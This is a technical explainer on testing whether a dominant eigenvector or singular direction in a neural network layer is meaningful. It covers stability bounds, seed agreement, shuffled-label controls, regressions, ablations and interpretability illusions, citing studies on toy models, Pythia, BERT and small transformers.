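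### What eigenspaces add

Eigenvalues discard much of the information in a weight matrix, but some of it can be recovered from the eigenspaces. An eigenspace is the set of all directions that share an eigenvalue, which for the pentagon is the whole plane. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) uses the eigenspaces of the frame operator, WWᵀ, to work out which features share dimensions.

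Their example is the last row of the table. Three features, for rock, paper and scissors, form a triangle in a plane. Two more, for heads and tails, point in opposite directions along a third axis. The frame operator has two eigenvalues of 1.5 in the plane and one of 2 along the axis. Three perpendicular features with squared lengths of 2, 1.5 and 1.5 would give the same eigenvalues, so one cannot tell from the spectrum alone that there are two groups.

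To recover the groups, Ivanov and colleagues calculate how much of each feature lies in each eigenspace. If P projects onto an eigenspace, the share of feature i in it is

|PWᵢ|² / |Wᵢ|².

Rock, paper and scissors each have a share of 1 in the plane and 0 on the axis, and the reverse holds for heads and tails. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular, so the two groups do not interfere. Reordering the features or rotating the hidden layer doesn't affect this result.

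The two features 60 degrees apart are each split between the first two eigenvectors, with a share of 0.75 on the first and 0.25 on the second. Because the features are known, we can see from these shares that the dominant eigenvector is a blend of the two rather than a feature.

Ivanov and colleagues also prove that if the numbers of dimensions used by each feature add up to the total number of dimensions in use, every feature lies entirely within one eigenspace. A feature uses |Wᵢ|²/λ̄ dimensions, where λ̄ is the average of the eigenvalues weighted by the feature's shares. This is at most |Wᵢ|² times the weighted average of 1/λ, and over all features these upper limits add up to the number of dimensions in use. If the features' actual dimensions have the same sum, every feature must be at its limit, which is possible only if it lies within one eigenspace. The triangle and pair meet this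 condition, since 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3. The two features 60 degrees apart use 0.8 dimensions each, a total of 1.6 out of 2, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

In 3,200 training runs of the toy model, with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, the total was close to the number of hidden dimensions. The match was slightly worse when features were very rarely active, and in those runs a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

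The method is seriously limited for discovering features because it requires their directions in advance. In the toy model, each input is a feature, so the columns of W provide these directions. In an image classifier's first layer, the columns correspond to pixels, so the analyst would have to obtain candidate directions another way. The analyst could then use the shares to check whether a dominant eigenvector matches one candidate or mixes several.

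Eigenspaces also can't separate groups that have the same eigenvalue. Two triangles in perpendicular planes produce a single four-dimensional eigenspace with eigenvalue 1.5, and all six features lie within it. If every feature belongs to a pair of opposites, WWᵀ is 2I, and every feature's share is 1. Ivanov and colleagues use the eigenspaces of the feature-by-feature matrix WᵀW to identify the arrangement within a group, but a full description still requires conditions they have checked only in toy models.

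### Evidence from larger models

Experiments on large transformers give further reasons not to ignore the lower end of a spectrum, although the results may not carry over to small networks. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) ranked the singular values of each weight matrix in the language model Pythia and divided them into ten equal groups. They then set one group at a time to zero in all matrices of the same type and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

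Removing the largest tenth always did substantial damage. But in the two matrices that widen and then narrow the activations within each block, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle.

One explanation is the shape of the matrix. In a square random matrix, many singular values are already close to zero, so training has little room to reduce them further. In a rectangular one, they all start well above zero, and training can push some below the bulk. For the 32 by 128 layer, the lower edge of the bulk is at an eigenvalue of 0.25, so an eigenvalue of 0.05 would be as clear a departure from chance as a large outlier.

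Deleting a small singular value can do more harm than deleting a medium one. One possible explanation is that, as in the two-neuron network, a direction with a small eigenvalue can pass on more variance than one with a larger eigenvalue if the inputs vary enough along it. Staats and colleagues found that the singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum aligned with eigenvectors of the input activations' covariance, which is consistent with this explanation. But their measure takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, so it doesn't show whether the inputs vary strongly along these directions.

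They interpret the alignment as confirmation that the outliers represent learned features. For the large outliers, inheritance from the data is another possibility.

Staats and colleagues found that the timing of the removal also mattered in BERT. Removing the smallest tenth of the singular values before training the model to answer yes-or-no questions had little effect on its final accuracy, but removing them after that training caused a sharp drop. A direction that seems unimportant in one version of a network can therefore be important after further training.

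The same researchers did not find this effect in a small image classifier with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. After normal training on CIFAR-10, the classifier lost almost no accuracy when they removed the smallest 20% of its singular values. But when they trained it so that the weights stayed close to their random starting values, the same removal caused a significant loss of accuracy.

In a related test, they froze the first two layers at their random initial weights and trained only the later ones. The network reached 46% accuracy, but this fell to chance when they removed singular values making up 80% of the frozen layers' total. The same removal lowered a fully trained network's accuracy only from 53.5% to 50%. The later layers had evidently learned to use many of the random directions, so a layer can be essential to the network even if it has no learned structure and no outlier.

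In the preprint *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) examined where the directions of known concepts lie relative to a spectrum. They studied 27 concepts, such as male versus female or a verb versus its past tense, in 17 language models. For each concept, they took the average difference between the final-layer activations for paired words as its direction. They then compared this direction with the eigenvectors of the weight matrix that has a row for each token the model can output.

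The concept directions lay mostly among the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. The researchers added eigenvectors, starting from the largest eigenvalue, until the set contained half of a concept direction's squared length. By then, the set accounted for an average of 93% of the sum of the matrix's eigenvalues, compared with 76% for random directions. The difference varied widely between models and was close to zero in one version of Llama.

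This result could have been an artifact of subtracting the activations for paired words, which cancels whatever the two words share. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis in a few of the models with directions from sparse autoencoders and from linear classifiers, and found the same pattern.

The result depends heavily on the choice of matrix and vectors. When Acharya and colleagues took the differences between the paired words' rows in the weight matrix, instead of between their activations, those differences concentrated among the eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. They also used the uncentred matrix, so its first eigenvector may largely reflect the average row. Their result doesn't show that activations vary little along the concept directions, because they compared activation directions with the spectrum of a weight matrix. Showing that would require the covariance of the activations.

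## Testing what the dominant direction does

Even when training produced the eigenvalue gap, the corresponding direction may barely affect the output, so the analyst has to test the direction itself. The first test is to repeat the measurement on a new sample and check that the direction stays the same, because a direction that changes with the sample isn't worth naming.

### Resampling and neighbouring checkpoints

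For activations, the simplest check is to split the probe inputs at random into two halves, compute the first eigenvector of each half's covariance, and measure the overlap between the two eigenvectors. Repeating this with many splits shows how much the overlap varies. If the samples come in groups, such as positions in an image or words in a text, each group should stay within one half. Otherwise near-duplicates land in both halves and make the direction look more stable than it is.

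Weights don't depend on the probe inputs, so the analyst can split the neurons instead and compare the input-side eigenvectors of the two halves. If a single neuron with very large incoming weights causes the gap, only the half containing that neuron will have the gap.

A theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 limits how far a change in a matrix can turn its eigenvectors. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that requires the eigenvalues of only one of the two matrices. For the first eigenvector, it is

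sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λ₁ − λ₂).

Here θ is the angle between the old and new eigenvectors, E is the difference between the two matrices, and ‖E‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of E. The gap in this formula is a difference, not a ratio.

Suppose the covariance is diag(9, 1) and the disturbance has size 0.5. The bound on the sine of the angle is 2 × 0.5/8 = 0.125, so the dominant eigenvector can turn by at most 7.2 degrees. If the disturbance adds 0.5 to both off-diagonal entries, the eigenvector actually turns by 3.6 degrees. With diag(9, 8), the bound rises to 1, which permits any angle, and the same disturbance turns the eigenvector by 22.5 degrees.

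Sampling noise is a common source of such disturbances. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) estimate its effect in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* For n independent, normally distributed inputs and two directions, the typical turn in radians is about

√(λ₁λ₂/n) / (λ₁ − λ₂).

With eigenvalues of 9 and 1, 100 inputs are enough to estimate the first eigenvector to within about 2 degrees. With eigenvalues of 9 and 8, the same accuracy requires 51,200 inputs. In a wider layer, the estimate can also rotate slightly toward each of the additional directions, so the total error is larger.

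A high overlap between halves rules out sampling noise and dependence on a few unusual inputs, but not a problem that both halves share. For example, if the analyst forgot to subtract the mean from a ReLU layer's activations, the spurious first direction would be almost identical in both halves.

Neighbouring checkpoints allow a similar comparison. For a weight matrix with first two singular values s₁ and s₂, Yu and colleagues' bound becomes

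sin θ ≤ 2(2s₁ + ‖E‖)‖E‖ / (s₁² − s₂²),

where E is now the change in W and ‖E‖ is its largest singular value. In the two-neuron network, where the squared singular values are 18 and 2, a change of size 0.2 can turn the dominant input direction by at most 12.5 degrees.

A direction that turns 3 degrees between checkpoints has an overlap of 0.997 with its predecessor, but after 30 such turns the same way, it is perpendicular to where it began. It therefore helps to compare each checkpoint with the final one as well.

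### When the first eigenvalues are close

If the first two eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual eigenvectors may be unstable even though the plane they span is stable. Principal angles measure how far apart two such planes or larger subspaces are. If the columns of V are the first k eigenvectors of one matrix and the columns of V′ are those of the other, the singular values of VᵀV′ are the cosines of the k principal angles. If all the angles are zero, the subspaces are identical, even if the eigenvectors have rotated within them.

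The bound on the largest principal angle, which *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) states in this form, is

sin Θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (λₖ − λₖ₊₁).

Only the gap after the last included eigenvalue matters. With eigenvalues of 9, 8 and 1 and a disturbance of size 0.5, the bound allows the first eigenvector to turn to any angle, but the plane of the first two eigenvectors can tilt by at most 8.2 degrees.

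Maennel and colleagues trained two separate groups of 30 image classifiers on random labels and computed the covariance of each group's first-layer filters. The fifth and sixth eigenvalues were nearly equal, at 0.107 and 0.104. The matching eigenvectors of the two groups were about 31 degrees apart, but both principal angles between the planes they span are only about 21 degrees when calculated from the published coefficients. The first eigenvalue, 0.281, was well above the second, 0.202, and the first eigenvectors of the two groups were 13 degrees apart.

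Even the first eigenvector was uncertain because each group contained only 1,920 filters. When the researchers compared the two halves of the image patch data, with about 27 million patches in each, the first eigenvectors were practically identical. A single small layer has far fewer than 1,920 neurons, so its weight covariance is a noisy estimate of what training tends to produce.

### Agreement between seeds

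A direction can be stable within one network and still be due to chance in its random starting weights. To check, the analyst trains the network again with several different seeds and compares the dominant directions. A seed is a number that fixes a run's random choices.

In the first layer, the comparison between runs should use input-side eigenvectors, because hidden neurons have no fixed order. Park and colleagues measure agreement by the self-overlap, the absolute cosine between the first eigenvectors of two runs, averaged over all pairs of runs. In their solvable model they compute it on the neuron side, which works because each neuron is an output with its own target, so the order is the same in every run.

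The average absolute cosine between two random directions in D dimensions is about √(2/(πD)), or 0.07 for 128 inputs. Ten seeds give 45 pairs, and their average would rarely exceed 0.09 if the directions were random. In their experiments on face photographs, Park and colleagues compute self-overlap from squared cosines, which have a chance level of 1/128 ≈ 0.008. Comparing an average absolute cosine of 0.07 with that level would make chance agreement look like a strong result.

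If every run's eigenvector is a common direction plus independent noise, the self-overlap, measured as an absolute cosine, is approximately each eigenvector's overlap with that common direction. A self-overlap of 0.44 means that a single run recovers the common direction only moderately well. Averaging the ten eigenvectors, after flipping signs so that they point the same way, raises the overlap to about 0.89. The average describes what the training set-up tends to produce, but an individual network need not contain exactly that direction.

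When several directions matter, Park and colleagues compare the subspaces of the first k singular vectors by averaging the squared cosines of their principal angles, for which the chance level is k/D. In the well-trained face networks, agreement exceeded chance over a wide range of k. In the networks trained with steps that were too large, which had mostly copied the principal components of the photographs, only the leading direction agreed. This contrast can't serve as a general test, because a task that depends on a single direction would also give agreement only at k = 1.

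In deeper layers, neuron order also affects the input-side eigenvectors. Networks can still be compared by running them all on the same inputs, projecting each network's activations onto its own dominant direction, and correlating the projections, because neuron order doesn't affect this correlation. The chance level is no longer 0.07, since even untrained networks pass on strong directions in the data, so the baseline should come from pairs of untrained networks.

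In *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features*, Jiang, Baek and Kolter (2023) used such correlations to compare 20 image classifiers, each trained on a different random selection of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. They took the first 50 principal components of each network's last hidden layer and grouped components whose projections correlated strongly. The 1,000 components formed 680 groups, so many had no counterpart in most other networks. The number of groups depends on the cut-off for a strong correlation. It probably overstates the differences between networks, because components with similar eigenvalues can rotate within a subspace that the networks share. Guth and colleagues compared whole covariances and found that image networks with different starting weights shared the same informative subspaces after alignment.

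When results differ between seeds, the analyst should describe a dominant direction as a property of one network, not of the task. The direction can still be meaningful, because two networks can solve a task differently and each may depend heavily on its own dominant direction.

### Runs with shuffled labels

Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the runs normally use the same data. The shuffled-label runs used as a null for the size of the gap can also show whether the dominant direction depends on the labels.

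A network trained on shuffled labels can still develop a dominant direction. The first gradient step moves the weights along b, the average of yx over the training examples. If the labels are unrelated to the inputs, b is sampling noise, but its expected squared length along each eigenvector of the input covariance is proportional to the eigenvalue. For 128-dimensional inputs with variance 100 along one direction and 1 along the others, the first direction accounts for 100/227 = 44% of the expected squared length. Its share in a single shuffle can range from almost nothing to well over half, so the analyst needs several shuffled runs.

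Maennel and colleagues prove a more general result for the first layer. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with mean zero, the starting weights favour no direction, and the labels are random. Then, averaged over many runs, the eigenvectors of the data covariance are also eigenvectors of the weight covariance. This is because any rotation that leaves the distribution of the inputs unchanged must also leave the distribution of the trained weights unchanged, which forces the two covariances to share eigenvectors. The result holds for any architecture after the first layer and any number of classes. The proof requires an optimizer that treats all input directions alike. The researchers include Adam, but Adam rescales each weight separately, so its updates depend on how the input axes are oriented.

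In experiments, a small image network's first-layer filters stayed closely aligned with the data covariance whether the labels were random or real. The researchers suggest that a patch of a few pixels carries almost no information about the image's class, so even real labels are nearly random for these filters.

Directions can rank differently by weight variance than by data variance. In fully connected networks trained on synthetic data, the weight variance first rose with the data variance and then fell, so the largest weight eigenvalue belonged to a direction of intermediate data variance. Comparing the dominant direction only with the first principal component of the inputs could therefore miss the match, so it is better to compare it with all the leading components.

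If the direction from the real run also appears in the shuffled runs, the inputs are enough to produce it. It may still be useful, since Maennel and colleagues found that training on random labels first could speed up later training on other images with real labels, although it slowed later training under other settings. If the direction is missing from the shuffled runs, it depends on the relation between inputs and labels. Networks usually take longer to fit shuffled labels, so this conclusion is safer if the direction is missing both after the same number of steps and at the same training error.

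### Regression on known variables

The next step is to find out what the direction represents. Let q be the first eigenvector of the activation covariance, m the mean activation vector and a the activation vector for some input. The projection p = q·(a − m) is one number per input. If the analyst knows properties of each input, such as its class, length or brightness, regressing p on them shows how well they predict it.

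The regression needs separate inputs for fitting and scoring because, with 128 candidate variables and 200 inputs, it will explain about 64% of the variance of pure noise on the inputs used for fitting and none on new inputs. Running the same regression on the first eigenvector of an untrained network is again a useful control.

The variable that best matches a dominant direction may not be the one the direction represents. Kitouni and colleagues trained networks to predict properties of atomic nuclei from the numbers of protons and neutrons, then used cosine similarity to compare the principal components of the last hidden layer with terms from nuclear theory. The first component matched the volume term of a standard formula for binding energy. This term is proportional to A, the total number of protons and neutrons. The formula also has a surface term proportional to A^⅔. If A is evenly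 spread between zero and some maximum, A and A^⅔ have a correlation of 0.99, so almost anything that matches one will match the other. A better test is to include both terms in a regression and check whether removing one worsens predictions on new inputs.

Other matches are harder to explain this way. The seventh component resembled the pairing term, which depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are odd or even. The fifth had a staircase pattern like a correction from nuclear shell theory. An analyst who studied only the dominant direction would have missed both components.

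A good regression rules out many wrong names for the direction, but it shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* urges the same caution about the many earlier studies that catalogued what information could be read from a network's activations.

### Removing, keeping and shifting the direction

To test whether the network uses the direction, the analyst changes the activations and runs the rest of the network on the result. There are three basic changes:

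```
p = q · (a - m)

remove:     a - p q
keep only:  m + p q
shift:      a + t q
```

Removing the direction means setting each activation's projection onto it to the average across inputs, while keeping only the direction means setting the rest of the activation to its average. Using the average instead of zero matters for ReLU layers, where a vector of zeros may be far from any activation the network normally produces. For the same reason, shifting activations along the direction should keep the projection within its observed range.

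A linear case shows why these tests can contradict the spectrum. If two activations have covariance diag(9, 1) and the output is 0.1a₁ + a₂, the output variance is 0.1² × 9 + 1² × 1 = 1.09.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation variance | 90% | 10% |
| Output variance lost by removing it | 0.09 (8%) | 1.00 (92%) |
| Output variance left when keeping only it | 0.09 | 1.00 |
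| Output change for a shift of length 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Output change for a shift of one standard deviation | 0.3 | 1 |

The first direction holds 90% of the activation variance but accounts for only 8% of the output variance, so a plot of the first component would show very little of what the output depends on.

In a real network, the effect of removing a direction means little without a comparison. The usual control is to remove random directions instead, but on average this changes the activations less than removing the dominant direction. In a layer of 64 neurons whose activation covariance has one eigenvalue of 9 and 63 of 1, a random direction has an average variance of 1.125. Removing the dominant direction changes the activations eight times as much in mean square, so it would probably have a larger effect on the output even if the output were equally sensitive to every direction.

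A fair control has equal variance, but by definition no other single direction has as much variance as the first. One option is to remove several lower directions whose eigenvalues add up to the first eigenvalue, here nine of them. Another is to move each activation vector as far as the removal did, but along a random direction r, by computing a − pr. In the linear example, moving the activations this way along the second direction changes the output by 9 in mean square, a hundred times the 0.09 from removing the first.

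For a linear output with weights c, removing the dominant direction q changes the output by λ₁(c·q)² in mean square. The second control, an equal movement in a random direction, changes it by λ₁|c|²/N on average. The ratio of the first change to the second is N times the overlap between c and q. In a layer of 128 neurons, a dominant direction with an overlap of 0.05 with the output weights therefore has 6.4 times the mean-square effect of a random one. In the two-dimensional example, the ratio is 0.02.

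Neither control is perfect in a nonlinear network. Removing nine directions may destroy nine different pieces of information, and a large movement along a direction that normally varies little can produce activations the later layers have never received. The result is more convincing if the dominant direction has a clearly larger effect than both controls. Small shifts mostly avoid these problems, but they measure only local sensitivity, which the gradient outer product also summarises.

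The network may still use a direction even if removing it has little effect. Another path through the network may carry the same information, or the direction may matter only for an output or a kind of input that the analyst didn't test.

Shifting a representation along a direction can also show what that direction does. Kitouni and colleagues moved the representation of the proton number along its principal components, while holding the other components fixed, and mapped the predicted binding energy. Moving along the first component raised or lowered the predictions overall but left the pattern of differences between them almost unchanged. Moving along the second and third components changed that pattern.

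### How much a few components retain

One can also keep the first k components, rather than only one, and plot the error against k. Kitouni and colleagues did this at several layers of their nuclear physics networks, setting the rest of the components to zero and passing the result through the remaining layers. Relatively few components recovered most of the performance, which they present as evidence that principal components are meaningful.

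The test supports the claim that the network mostly uses a small subspace, but it can't show that the individual components mean anything. Keeping the first k components gives exactly the same result as keeping any other set of axes that spans the same subspace. The result would therefore be the same whether two features lined up with the first two eigenvectors or were blended across them.

What counts as "most of the performance" also depends on how one measures the error. The first component of the nuclear network followed the general upward trend in binding energy, which accounts for most of the variation in the target. An error averaged over all nuclei would give little weight to the odd–even effect on the seventh component. Similarly, in the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, two components were enough for the easy property but left accuracy on the hard one at chance. It helps to plot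 a separate curve for each output or type of input, so that an average doesn't hide these differences.

### Checking new kinds of input

Principal components depend on the inputs used to compute them, so a test on similar inputs can overstate how much they matter on other inputs. Suppose the output is a₁ + a₂, where the activations a₁ and a₂ are uncorrelated and have variances of 9 and 1. Keeping only the first direction preserves 90% of the output variance. If new inputs swap the two variances, the same direction preserves only 10%, although the network hasn't changed.

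Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found this problem in small transformers. They trained two-layer networks on sequences of nested brackets with 20 bracket types, and tested whether the networks could predict a closing bracket far from its opening one. They then simplified the second attention layer by projecting its keys and queries, the vectors that determine which earlier positions each position reads, onto their leading singular directions. They computed these directions from 1,000 training sequences.

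With four directions, the simplified networks made nearly all the same predictions as the originals on new sequences with familiar patterns of opening and closing. On unfamiliar patterns, the simplified networks often gave different answers, while the originals remained almost perfectly accurate. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, a simplified network with eight directions failed at some depths where the original succeeded. An analyst who relied on the simplified network would therefore have underestimated what the original had learned.

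The leading directions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even. This is often enough for familiar sequences, but unfamiliar ones require finer distinctions that account for less of the variance. Including new kinds of input when computing the directions might help, but Friedman and colleagues expect that the leading directions could still miss a weakly represented feature.

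The researchers repeated the test on four-layer transformers trained to complete Java code. The simplified networks matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The effect was largest for one attention head that helped copy words from earlier in a function. After they reduced this head to 16 directions, the network gave the original prediction for 75% of repeated words in Java, but for as few as 61% in the other languages. Java functions nested more deeply than those in training showed no visible difference, so a new kind of input doesn't always expose a problem.

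Simplifying a network doesn't always make it generalise worse. Friedman and colleagues forced each position in the bracket network to read from only its highest-scoring earlier position, a change that used no training data. The simplified network did slightly better than the original on deep nesting, but its predictions still differed from the original's, so it was an inaccurate account of the original network.

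These experiments all used small models and simplified only one part of the network at a time. They also kept at least four directions, so an explanation based on a single dominant direction needs at least as strict a test. The analyst should choose new inputs before looking at the results, then repeat the removal, keep-only and shift tests on them without recomputing the direction.

### What each result supports

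The table assumes that the first eigenvalue has already passed a suitable test against chance.

| Observed pattern | Warranted statement |
|---|---|
| Large gap, no further tests | This matrix has one unusually strong direction. |
| First eigenvector unstable, plane of the first two stable | The layer has a dominant plane, and its individual axes are arbitrary. |
| Stable in one network, different in other seeds | This network has a dominant direction that the task doesn't determine. |
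| Same in all seeds and with shuffled labels | The inputs and training set-up are enough to produce the direction. |
| Same in all seeds, absent with shuffled labels | The direction depends on the relation between inputs and labels. |
| A known variable predicts the projection on held-out inputs | The direction carries information about that variable. |
| Removal has a larger effect than random and equal-variance controls | The network uses the direction for this output on these inputs. |
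| Removal has no larger effect than the controls | The tests found no special role for the direction in this output. |
| Keeping only the direction preserves the output on familiar inputs | The direction is sufficient for those inputs. |
| The effects persist on new kinds of input | The account also holds for the kinds tested. |

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes recent calls for interpretability research to make claims that others can reproduce and prove wrong. For a claim about a dominant direction, a report should disclose:

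- the matrix, including the layer, whether the analyst subtracted the mean, and whether activations come from before or after the activation function
- the number and source of the probe inputs, and the training step of each checkpoint
- the leading eigenvalues, with the null used for comparison and the number of layers, checkpoints and summaries tested
- the number of seeds, every pairwise overlap, and whether the overlaps are absolute or squared cosines
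- the results with shuffled labels and the match with the leading principal components of the inputs
- all the variables tried in the regression, with scores on held-out inputs
- the exact form of each intervention, the size of the shifts, and the effect of every control
- the results on new kinds of input, including those where the explanation failed
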